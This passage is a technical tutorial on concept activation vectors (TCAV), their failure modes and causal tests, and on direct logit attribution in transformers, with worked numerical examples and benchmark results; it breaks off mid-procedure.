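If, for the same input, sensitivity is positive for v₁ and negative for v₂, then v₂ must differ in direction from Jv₁, so the two CAVs represent different things even though they have the same name. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that they may capture different components of a concept. In their visualisations, the "car" direction produced box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

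They recommend computing CAVs in several layers. An analyst can also calculate Jv₁ and compare it with v₂ to see how much the direction has changed. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a stronger remedy, which decodes one shared representation of the concept into a CAV for each layer. This should make scores easier to compare, but they will agree partly because the CAVs come from the same representation. If the original CAVs all include grass, the shared representation probably will too.

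In the melanoma study, the ruler concept appeared to support a melanoma prediction in one layer and oppose it in another. The CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so neither layer was clearly the right choice. Adding a ruler to photographs of the same lesions would test its effect better than choosing between the layers.

### Where the concept appears in the image

Because a flattened CAV keeps separate entries for each position, it may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general if all the example stripes are on the left. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by putting the CAV back into its grid and calculating the length of the vector at each position:

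spatial norm at (i, j) = √(Σ v(i, j, d)²), summed over the channels d

If the left position has entries (3, 4) and the right has (0, 0), the spatial norms are 5 and 0. The gradient on the right then does not affect the concept sensitivity.

The researchers tested this with a version of Elements that included classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They fitted separate CAVs to stripes on the left, stripes on the right and stripes anywhere. For this class, the general and left-hand CAVs had high TCAV scores, while the right-hand CAVs' scores often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The same was true of triangles. This result is correct because position is part of the class definition, and it shows that position-specific CAVs can reveal whether a network treats both sides of an image alike. A vision transformer showed a similar but smaller difference.

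An even map of spatial norms doesn't show that a CAV is independent of position. If the map is an average, the individual CAVs may still be uneven, as they were for stripes in an ImageNet classifier, where the differences averaged out over many refits. A single CAV can also have equal norms but opposite directions in different places. If its components are (3, 4) on the left and (−3, −4) on the right, both norms are 5, but the CAV responds positively to a feature on one side and negatively to it on the other. Testing the CAV on images with the concept in different places would reveal this.

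In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders had its highest norms at the top of the image. The researchers randomly flipped the example images horizontally and vertically, which corrected a bias in the examples, and then refitted the CAV. Accuracy improved, and TCAV scores for the confounders were significant in more layers, but the spatial norms changed little and the network's representation remained asymmetrical.

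### Deliberate manipulation

Someone could also create such errors deliberately. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) caused TCAV to give misleading results by making small changes to the concept images, without changing the network being explained. These changes could make an important concept appear unimportant, or an irrelevant one appear important. For example, with altered pictures of corgis, the concept "corgi" seemed to support the class "honeycomb".

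The effect varied with the concept, class and layer, and images altered for one network also worked to some extent on others. Brown and Kvinge call the small set of concept images a single point of failure. The misleading results persisted across 70 sets of comparison images, so the usual significance test, which keeps the concept set fixed, does not guard against them.

Schnoor and colleagues (2025) studied a different worst case by changing the CAV itself. They found directions that raised or lowered the sensitivities of chosen classes, and with them the TCAV scores. This shows how much the result depends on the direction, but not how often ordinary example images would produce such an error. They leave a general study of robustness to future work.

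An auditor can reduce the risk by collecting a second set of concept images, independently of whoever supplied the first, and comparing the CAVs fitted to each set. Publishing the images and the CAVs would also let others repeat the check. Neither step helps if both image sets share an accidental bias, so agreement between the CAVs is evidence against tampering but does not prove that they represent the concept.

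### What adversarial and orthogonal CAVs address

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make CAVs more stable and better at finding images that contain a concept. For their adversarial CAV, they make small, calculated changes to the example inputs before fitting, to move the concept and comparison activations further apart. A variant also makes the comparison activations perpendicular to the space that the concept activations span. Both methods average several classifiers fitted to different random examples.

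The researchers repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds and measured recall, the share of relevant test images that each CAV retrieved. For the concept "fins" in VGG16, mean recall of shark images was 18% with ordinary CAVs, 77% with adversarial CAVs and 80% with the orthogonal variant. For "tail", mean recall of cat images was 52%, 81% and 67% respectively, and the standard deviation between seeds was 21, 6 and 13 percentage points.

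These methods therefore address instability caused by random comparison examples. They don't address entanglement, because they separate a concept's images from comparison images rather than one named concept from another. If all the red examples are triangles, the space of red activations also represents triangles. Removing that space from the comparison activations could make the "red" CAV respond even more strongly to triangles.

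Higher recall may reflect entanglement. The adversarial changes increase the network's score for the class it already predicts. If the network classifies pictures of fins as sharks, the changes make the pictures' activations more shark-like, and the resulting CAV may retrieve sharks by features other than fins. Testing the CAV on sharks with their fins hidden and on other animals with visible fins would show whether it detects fins or other shark features. Soni and colleagues also found that adversarial CAVs were less affected by test images altered to fool the network, but this doesn't show that they resist altered concept images like those Brown and Kvinge used.

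## From sensitivity to a claim that the model uses the concept

Suppose an analyst has ruled out entanglement and similar errors, so the CAV named "striped" really does represent stripes. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "zebra" then means that a very small step along the CAV raises the zebra logit for 90% of zebra photographs. It is tempting to conclude that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, but that could mean any of four things:

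- The layer encodes stripes.
- Adding stripes to an image would raise its zebra logit.
- A particular photograph contained stripes, and they raised its zebra logit.
- The network relies on stripes across the photographs it normally receives.

Held-out accuracy is the evidence that the model encodes the concept. The TCAV score is based on how the model's output would change if a very small amount of stripes were added. It doesn't depend on whether a photograph has any stripes. If the zebra logit is 3 × stripes + 2 × mane, the sensitivity to stripes is 3 for every image, even one of a rare white zebra, where stripes contribute nothing to the logit. How much the model relies on stripes also depends on how often they occur and whether other features would produce the same answer without them.

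### Saturation

Let c be the amount of stripes in an image, and suppose the zebra logit is 4 × min(c, 1). The logit rises until c reaches 1 and then stays at 4. For a photograph with c = 2, a small change in c does not change the logit, so the sensitivity is zero. Removing the stripes would lower the logit by 4. If every zebra photograph were like this, the TCAV score would be 0, although the whole logit came from stripes. Sensitivity may be most likely to miss a concept in the clearest examples of a class, because they contain more of the concept than the amount at which the logit stops rising.

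The opposite error occurs when a logit rises steeply but soon levels off. If the logit is 10 × min(c, 0.01), an image without stripes has a sensitivity of 10, but adding stripes can raise its logit by at most 0.1.

A large enough step along the CAV can reveal saturation. In the first example, reducing c from 2 to 1 has no effect, but reducing it to 0 does. Even removing a concept completely can fail to show that the model uses it if another feature can substitute for it. If the logit is 4 × min(stripes + mane, 1) and both features equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 4.

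### Movement that no real image produces

A step along a CAV may also lead to activations that no real image produces. Suppose one number in a layer records stripes and another records edges. Stripes consist of edges, so in this example the two numbers are always equal: plain images are at (0, 0) and fully striped ones at (1, 1). A CAV of (1, 0) then measures stripes perfectly. Consider two networks with different zebra logits:

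| | Plain image (0, 0) | Striped image (1, 1) | Sensitivity along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: 6 × stripes − 2 × edges | 0 | 4 | +6 |
| Network B: −2 × stripes + 6 × edges | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The two networks give the same logit for every real image, yet their TCAV scores are 1 and 0. The training data gave no basis for choosing between them, because their logits differ only on inputs that have stripes but no edges. Adding stripes to a real image raises the logit by 4 in both networks.

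### Changing the concept in the input

One way to avoid both problems is to change the concept in the input itself and measure the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, and E is an average over images. do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. If cars often appear beside bicycles, cars could then seem to matter to a bicycle classifier even if editing them out has no effect.

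The researchers tested TCAV on images they could edit. In one set, a network classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was colour. In the other, a network distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They trained networks on datasets that varied in how strongly the concept was associated with the class.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | Comparison without editing | TCAV score |
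|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In a further test with bars, 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Changing the colour had no effect on the model's output, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the score was high because colour was correlated with class.

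A TCAV score counts signs and is neutral at 0.5, so it is not on the same scale as the causal effect. A score of 0.96 beside an effect of 0.39 therefore does not by itself show that TCAV overestimates the effect. Within each set of images, TCAV ranks the networks almost exactly as the causal effect does, but so would any measure that tracked the correlation in the data. The zero effects are stronger evidence against TCAV, but the two measures use different outputs. The causal effect uses the classifier's output, which for two classes is typically a probability, while TCAV uses logits. If a change of colour moved the logit difference from 10 to 11, the probability would rise by only 0.00003, and TCAV might have detected a real response that was too weak to matter. Measuring the causal effect in logits would show whether this happened.

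When direct editing was impractical, the researchers trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differed only in the concept. Estimates from these pairs were within 0.07 of the true effect in all eight cases in the table. A second version, which edits a given image, was less accurate and estimated 0.04 where the true effect was 0.39. A generative model can also learn the correlation it is meant to remove, for example by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. The researchers therefore recommend checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a random label has almost none.

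### Edited restaurant reviews

For text, people can make the edits. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid workers to change what each review said about food, service, ambiance or noise while preserving the rest. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster" in a review that still praised the decor. Five people rated each of the resulting 15,089 texts. When an edit changed the food from bad to good, the average human rating rose by 1.84 stars and a BERT classifier's rating rose by 1.90.

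The researchers then measured how well explanation methods predict the change in BERT's five output probabilities for each edit. They rescaled TCAV's raw sensitivities and used those instead of the usual count of signs. In the table, a direction error of 0 means the predicted change has the right direction, and random guesses score 1. The size error compares only the magnitudes of the predicted and actual changes.

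| Method | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Average difference between reviews with different labels | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Another review with the labels the edit would produce | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Removing the concept from the activations (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.73 |

TCAV did no better than guessing on direction, and this also held for three other networks and for versions of the task with two or three classes. It did better than guessing on size with two classes, where its error for BERT was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for guessing and 0.19 for the substitute review.

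TCAV may have failed partly because of how Abraham and colleagues set up the test. They fitted each CAV to separate reviews that express an opinion on an aspect from reviews that don't. The "food" CAV therefore represents mentioning food, whether the writer liked it or not. TCAV's inputs also didn't indicate whether an edit made the food better or worse. The two edits have opposite true effects, so similar predictions for them can't both be right. A fairer test would fit the CAV to good and bad food and reverse its sign when the edit makes the food worse. The result still matters to anyone who uses a CAV for "food" to predict what a change in food quality would do.

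### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates the texts from an explicit causal model, which specifies, for instance, how an applicant's gender influences education and work experience. The language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the values of these variables. To change a concept, the researchers update everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author persona and template. The other two datasets cover disease detection and violence against nurses.

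The benchmark tests CAVs through ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among several CAVs according to what each adds to the others. For one disease classifier, the three concepts with the largest effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, but ConceptSHAP ranked dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness highest. It also found only one of the top three concepts for a violence classifier. The best method, which compares each text with a similar one in which the concept is changed, found all three for the disease classifier and two for the violence classifier. These results count against this use of CAVs, but they don't test the TCAV score itself.

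*LIBERTy* also measures a different effect from *CEBaB*. Changing an applicant's gender can change the education described in the statement, and the reference effect includes the consequences of that change in education. A CAV that isolated gender perfectly would leave those consequences out. Someone investigating discrimination between equally qualified applicants needs to hold education fixed, but someone predicting how different groups will fare may want to let it vary.

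Researchers also apply this approach to other kinds of explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) removes or replaces concepts in questions to check whether a language model's explanations match what changes its answers. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) examines whether each concept representation in a network carries only its own effect. It estimates the effects from existing examples instead of edited ones, so it needs examples that are comparable in other respects.

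### Removing and adding a direction

Analysts can also intervene inside the network. To remove a concept, they replace the activation's component along the CAV with a typical value for images without the concept:

h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · z)v

Here v is the CAV scaled to length one, and z is the average activation of images without the concept. To add the concept, they replace z with the average activation of images that have it. Removing the concept tests whether it mattered for an input. In the first saturation example, removing stripes from the photograph with c = 2 lowers the logit by 4, while adding more doesn't change it. Adding the concept tests whether it could have mattered. For a plain image, adding stripes raises the logit and removing them doesn't change it.

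Removing a concept's direction can damage other information. In the earlier four-image example, stripes moved the activation by (1, 0) and brightness moved it by (1, 1), and the logit was the first number plus twice the second. The plain images were at (0, 0) and (3, 3). Removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first number in every image to the plain images' average, 1.5. The dark plain image's logit rises by 1.5 and the bright one's falls by 1.5, although neither image has stripes.

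Removing the classifier direction (1, −1) leaves the plain images unchanged but moves the striped image at (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This raises the logit from 1 to 1.5, whereas erasing the stripes from the picture would lower it to 0. The correct procedure here is to measure the stripes with (1, −1) and subtract that amount of (1, 0), which moves (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (4, 3) to (3, 3). Analysts can check a removal by applying it to images without the concept, whose outputs should barely change, and by comparing its effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

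Removing one direction may also leave the concept readable from others. INLP, the removal method in *CEBaB*, therefore fits a new classifier after each removal and removes the new classifier's direction too. *CEBaB* ran ten rounds, although linear classifiers could no longer detect the concept after four or five, and each extra round risks removing something else. INLP had the lowest direction error for BERT but was no better than guessing for GPT-2. In *LIBERTy*, a related method, LEACE, put pairs of effects in the right order 46% of the time on the disease data, compared with 75% for the best matching method.

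### Removing known shortcuts

Concept removal is useful when a network has learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting such networks when data are scarce. In four of its nine datasets, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other lacked it. Each of these four had 800 training images, and only eight per class broke the pattern. A network trained to judge the brightness of a small square learned to use the background instead. It scored 97.5% on validation images with the same bias, but 51.1% when images that broke the pattern counted as much as those that fit it.

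The researchers fitted CAVs to the shortcuts, and two methods used them. One removed the CAV's direction and retrained the later layers, while the other retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV. A third method, which used no CAV, generated edited images that changed the network's answer. A teacher model labelled these images, and the network then trained on those whose correct answer had not changed. The table gives accuracy averaged with equal weight over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

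| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | CAV removed | Sensitivity penalised | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

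Removing the CAV improved accuracy in all nine datasets, including four in which one class was split evenly between images with and without the shortcut feature. This is evidence that the networks had relied on something along the CAVs, but the size of the improvement isn't a reliable measure of how much, because retraining alone could have improved the networks. Repeating the procedure with random directions would separate the two effects. Editing images gave the best result in six of the nine datasets, but it also used a teacher trained on unbiased data.

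Small samples made the CAV methods fragile. Most validation sets had only two images for each combination that broke the pattern, so the researchers often couldn't identify the best settings. On the follicles, they chose an SVM direction that gave 76.6%, although the difference of means with the same settings would have given 81.1%. The best layer for removing gender also differed between the two versions of the blond-hair dataset.

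The methods also require knowing which images contain the shortcut. When the researchers inferred this by clustering saliency maps, accuracy with the sensitivity penalty fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the smiling task. In the blond-hair images, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender.

### From a hypothesis to a finding

TCAV is still useful. Nicolson and colleagues, who documented several of its errors, say these are no reason to stop using CAVs. In the shortcut study, fitting a CAV usually took seconds, whereas *CEBaB* needed 254 workers to study four concepts. Abraham and colleagues also note that concept-based methods let researchers explore new hypotheses about concepts that their dataset doesn't label. An analyst can screen dozens of concepts with TCAV and reserve the more laborious tests for the most promising.

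Kim and colleagues found a high score for "arms" in the dumbbell class, which suggests that arms raise the dumbbell logit. To test this, an analyst could edit the arms out of a representative sample of dumbbell photographs, and remove equally large patches of background as a control. If removing the arms lowers the logit more than removing background does, the arms mattered in those photographs. Pasting arms into pictures of other gym equipment would show whether they also raise the logit when there is no dumbbell.

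To claim that the network relies on arms, we also need to know how often arms occur in the photographs and how often removing them changes the answer. If 60% of the photographs contain arms and removing them lowers the "dumbbell" logit by 2, the average drop across all the photographs is 1.2. But if the "dumbbell" logit is always at least 5 higher than any other and the other logits don't change, the network would still answer "dumbbell" every time.

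Screening can also miss concepts that matter. A saturated concept may have a TCAV score near 0 and never reach the second stage, so analysts should also test some low-scoring concepts that they have other reasons to suspect. A quick first check is to partly remove the concept from the activations and measure sensitivity again, because the logit may start to respond once the concept is no longer saturated.

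## Splitting a logit into the contributions of a model's components

In direct logit attribution (DLA), the analyst runs a transformer on one prompt, records what each component adds to the residual stream at the last position, and calculates how much each addition raises or lowers a chosen logit. This works because nearly every step between the components' outputs and the logits is linear. DLA needs no example sets or fitted classifier.

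### From the residual stream to a logit

Let r be the final residual stream at the last position, which is the sum of the component outputs c₁ to cₙ. GPT-2 normalises r with LayerNorm before it applies the unembedding. In the notation of Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, its formula is essentially

LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ) / s + β

Here μ is the average of the entries of r, s is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model learns the gain vector γ and the offset vector β in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Many recent models instead use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of r's entries without subtracting μ.

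Only the division by s is not linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so the analyst can apply it to each component separately. The gain can be merged into the unembedding. If U(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, let u(y) = γ ⊙ U(y). With each component's own average already subtracted,

logit(y) = u(y) · c₁ / s + u(y) · c₂ / s + … + u(y) · cₙ / s + b(y)

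The constant b(y) comes from β and any bias in the unembedding. Each of the other terms is one component's direct contribution to the logit. Some models also have fixed bias vectors inside their attention and MLP layers. These also enter the residual stream, so the sum must include them, either as separate terms or as part of a component's term.

Every step of the derivation is exact if s is the value the model computed on this prompt. Gao and Gao call the result an identity and use it to check their measurements. The sum of the contributions differed from the model's own logit difference by an average of 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3. These gaps must come from rounding or from how they recorded the components, because the identity itself is exact.

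*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls the same calculation a "fixed-scale approximation". The formula is exact for a run that took place, but only approximate as a prediction of what would happen if a component wrote nothing. Removing the output of a component that contributes 2 to a logit would not necessarily lower the logit by 2, even with all the other components held fixed, because the scale s depends on every component and would also change. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found an average discrepancy of about half the size of the true effect, which a later section explains.

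The term "direct effect" can hide this distinction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses it for the contribution calculated with a fixed scale, while Baroni and colleagues use it for the change in the logit when they subtract the component and recalculate the scale.

Some researchers leave out the normalisation. Wang and colleagues did so when they projected the outputs of attention heads onto the unembedding vectors of names, because the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results. Leaving out s affects comparisons between prompts, because s varies from one prompt to another. A dot product of 6 contributes 0.6 to the logit if s is 10, but 0.3 if s is 20. Comparisons within one prompt aren't affected, because s divides every contribution by the same number. Leaving out γ can change even the ranking of components within a prompt,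 because γ multiplies each entry of a component's output by a different number.

### A worked example

Suppose the model is completing the sentence about Mary and John. It has a two-dimensional residual stream, four components and no biases, and it uses RMSNorm. With the gain included, the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "Mary", (1, 2) for "John" and (1, −1) for "the". The table gives the dot products before division by the scale.

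| Component | Output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Head A | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| MLP | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | (2, 1.5) | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

To compare "Mary" with "John", the analyst subtracts one unembedding vector from the other, which gives the direction (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). The dot product of this direction with a component's output is that component's contribution to the logit difference. The embedding contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, head A contributes 2, head B contributes −1 and the MLP contributes −0.5. The total is 0.5, the same as the dot product of (1, −1) with the final stream (2, 1.5).

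The root mean square of (2, 1.5) is about 1.77, but this example uses a scale of 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. Dividing by 2 gives contributions of 0, 1, −0.5 and −0.25, which sum to a logit difference of 0.25. "Mary" is then about 1.28 times (e^0.25) as probable as "John".

A component's contribution is easier to interpret than its percentage of the total, which can be misleading because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. Here, head A's contribution is four times the total. If the MLP contributed −0.9 instead of −0.5, the total before scaling would be 0.1, and head A's unchanged contribution would be 20 times the total.

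The embedding's term depends only on the last token (and, in models such as GPT-2, on its position), so it can reflect only what that token predicts by itself. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". In the sentence about Mary and John, the last token is "to". Its embedding is the same whoever the sentence is about, so its dot product with (1, −1) can't depend on which name occurs twice.

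A contribution also compares a component's output with zero. If head A wrote (2, 0) for every prompt, it would still contribute 2 to this logit difference, but it would not help identify "Mary" as the right answer here. To isolate the prompt-specific part, an analyst can subtract the component's average contribution over a reference set. For this task, the set could include the same sentences with the two names swapped. After the subtraction, a head that always favours "Mary" would contribute zero, while a head that favours whichever name is correct would keep its contribution.

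### Choosing the rival token

In the table, head B adds 1 to the logit for "Mary", the right answer, but 2 to the logit for "John". It therefore makes "Mary" less probable relative to "John", which the "Mary" column alone doesn't show. The embedding adds 1.5 to both logits, so it favours neither. Taking the difference between the two logits removes whatever a component adds equally to both.

The result depends on the rival token. With "the" as the rival, the direction is (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2). Head B now contributes +2, as much as head A, and the embedding contributes 1.5. An analyst could therefore describe head B as working against the answer or as one of the two largest contributors to it. Both descriptions are correct, because head B promotes both names over "the" but promotes "John" more than "Mary".

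Wang and colleagues found that, over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The correct name's average probability was still only 49%, so the model gave roughly half of the probability to tokens other than these two names. A component that makes the model predict a name, whichever name it is, may matter a great deal for the answer but contribute nothing to the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

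A good rival differs from the answer only in the property under study. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues "A report about the Impressionists". The model gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Both are present-tense forms of the same verb, so the comparison isolates the choice between singular and plural. Comparing "has" with "had" would isolate tense instead and could point to different components.

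If there is no obvious rival, the analyst can compare the answer with the average token. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that their average is zero, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) subtracts the average unembedding vector from the answer's. In the example, the three unembedding vectors average (4/3, 2/3), and subtracting this from (2, 1) leaves (2/3, 1/3). Head B then contributes +1/3, so it again appears to support "Mary". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, most of which would make no sense at the end of this sentence, so a component can score well on this measure by promoting names in general. To explain why the model chose one name over the other, the analyst still has to use the other name as the rival.

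### Source positions within an attention head

A head's contribution can be split further, by the positions from which the head moves information. At the last position, the head gives each position j an attention weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the stream at each position by two learned matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, which combine into one matrix W_OV. Its output is the weighted sum of the results. If d is the logit-difference direction with the gain included, the contribution of position j through this head is

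contribution of j = αⱼ × d · (W_OV xⱼ) / s

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it, after the normalisation at the start of the layer. These contributions add up to the head's total, apart from any bias.

Suppose head A gives "Mary" a weight of 0.75 and "John" a weight of 0.25. The vectors W_OV xⱼ are (3, −1) for "Mary" and (−1, 3) for "John". The head's output is then 0.75(3, −1) + 0.25(−1, 3) = (2, 0), as in the table. Before scaling, "Mary" contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3 to the logit difference, and "John" contributes 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

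Attention weights alone would not reveal this, because a position with a high weight contributes nothing if the vector the head moves from it is perpendicular to d. This matters because many heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. Gao and Gao studied heads that look up the right label among worked examples in a prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that did this most sharply still gave the first token 42% to 45% of their attention. Gao and Gao interpret the first token as a place where the heads put attention they don't give to the examples, though they note that what the heads copy from it has some effect.

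The formula holds the attention weights at their recorded values, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. With the weights fixed, the head's output is linear in the streams it reads. The contributions therefore show which positions supplied what the head wrote, but not why the head attended to those positions.

Adding up the contributions of neighbouring positions gives the contribution of a passage. Zeng and colleagues use these sums to find the heads that favour the user's request over the system's conflicting instruction when the model chooses its first token. They then rescale the vectors that those heads copy from the two passages. Doubling one of these vectors doubles that position's contribution through the head and leaves the other positions' contributions unchanged. By contrast, raising an attention weight would lower the other weights, because they add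 up to 1.

An earlier study, Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, turns the two passages' contributions into shares. If C_A is the total for the system's instruction and C_B the total for the user's, the shares are

S_A = C_A / (C_A + C_B) and S_B = C_B / (C_A + C_B)

Zeng treats shares with opposite signs as evidence of conflict, and counts the system's instruction as the winner if S_A is positive and S_B is negative. This rule can pick the wrong winner when the two contributions add up to a negative number. If C_A is −3 and C_B is 1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the system's instruction counts as the winner even though it lowered the logit of the chosen token by 3. Reporting C_A and C_B directly avoids the problem.

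Attribution is also difficult because a position in a later layer no longer represents only its own token, since earlier heads have moved information into it. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues estimate how much of each input token is mixed into each position, and divide the position's contribution to the logit among the tokens in those proportions. In their illustration, the model predicts "time", and two positions contribute 10 and 4 to that word's logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the content at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. This assumes that tokens mix in fixed proportions, which is only approximately true.

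They tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines the right word, and on the task with two names. The contributions ranked the relevant earlier words higher than methods based on gradients or word deletion did, both with and without the correction for mixing. The correction helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. But the test assumes that the model relies on the same words as a grammarian would. If the model used some other cue, a method that correctly identified that cue would score poorly.

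The same arithmetic limits how much a single head can contribute. Gao and Gao derive an upper bound from the head's attention weight, the size of the vectors it moves and the scale s. If no head can contribute more than β, a logit difference of M that comes directly from heads requires at least M/β of them. They report that no head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2, so no single head could account for a difference of 1.3, which would require at least seven.

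### Neurons within an MLP layer

An MLP layer also writes a sum. Each of its neurons has an activation aᵢ, which depends on the prompt, and an output vector wᵢ, which is fixed after training. The layer adds up aᵢwᵢ over all its neurons, so neuron i contributes

aᵢ × (d · wᵢ) / s

to the logit difference, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues set out in their primer. The dot product d · wᵢ depends only on the model's weights. An analyst can therefore work out in advance which tokens a neuron promotes, and then use the prompt to find out how strongly it does so.

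A layer's total contribution can be small because large contributions from its neurons cancel. In the example, the MLP wrote (−0.5, 0). It might have one neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (1, 0), and another with an activation of 2.5 and an output vector of (−1, 0). Before scaling, their contributions are +2 and −2.5. The layer as a whole seems to matter less than either head, but one of its neurons contributes as much as head A, and the other counts against "Mary" more than head B does.

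GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, or 36,864 in total, so analysts usually look only at those with the largest contributions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares these contributions with a second measurement, the change in the logits when the researchers altered a neuron's direct path to the output. For the three most important neurons in one layer, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern but different magnitudes.

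The split stops at the neurons' outputs. A neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of its input, so its contribution can't simply be divided among the earlier components that produced that input. The split therefore shows that a neuron promoted "Mary", but not what activated it.

### From the logit lens to direct logit attribution

The logit lens, DLA's forerunner, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. This shows which token the model would predict at that point. In GPT-2, these early predictions tend to approach the final one gradually.

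The lens gives a running total of the contributions that DLA gives separately. If the components in the example write in the order of the table, the lens readings before scaling are 0, 2, 1 and 0.5, which change by the contributions 2, −1 and −0.5. With scaling, these changes no longer match the DLA contributions exactly, because the lens divides each reading by the scale of the stream at that point, while DLA divides every contribution by the final scale. The root mean square of the stream is 2.06 before the MLP writes and 1.77 afterwards, so the lens reading falls from 0.49 to 0.28, a change of −0.20 when calculated from the unrounded readings. DLA divides the MLP's −0.5 by 1.77, which gives a contribution of −0.28.

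The logit lens works better for some models than for others. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. DLA can also mislead when an early component writes information in a form that later layers have to convert before the unembedding can use it. DLA may then give that component a contribution close to zero, or one with a misleading sign, even though the model depends on the information.

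Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and expanded the logits into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output. A path passes through each layer either directly or through one of its heads. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads and no MLPs would have 13¹², or about 23 trillion, types of path. DLA groups together all the paths that end in the same component, which leaves 145 terms for such a model, one for each of the 144 heads and one for the embedding. This grouping makes the method practical, but it also attributes each path's entire contribution to the last component on that path.

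Wang and colleagues first replaced activations along chosen paths to find the heads that affect the output, then used projections onto names to examine which name each head was writing.

The same decomposition works for models that compare images with text. In a 2024 study, Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which represents an image and a caption as vectors and scores how well they match by the vectors' similarity. The image's vector is largely a sum of the outputs of the image network's components, and the caption's vector takes the place of the unembedding vector. The dot product of the two then splits into one contribution per component or, within an attention head, one per image region.

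### The procedure

For a model with LayerNorm, the calculation takes one run of the model:

```
run the model on the prompt
save the embedding and every head and MLP output at the last position
s = the final normalisation scale at the last position
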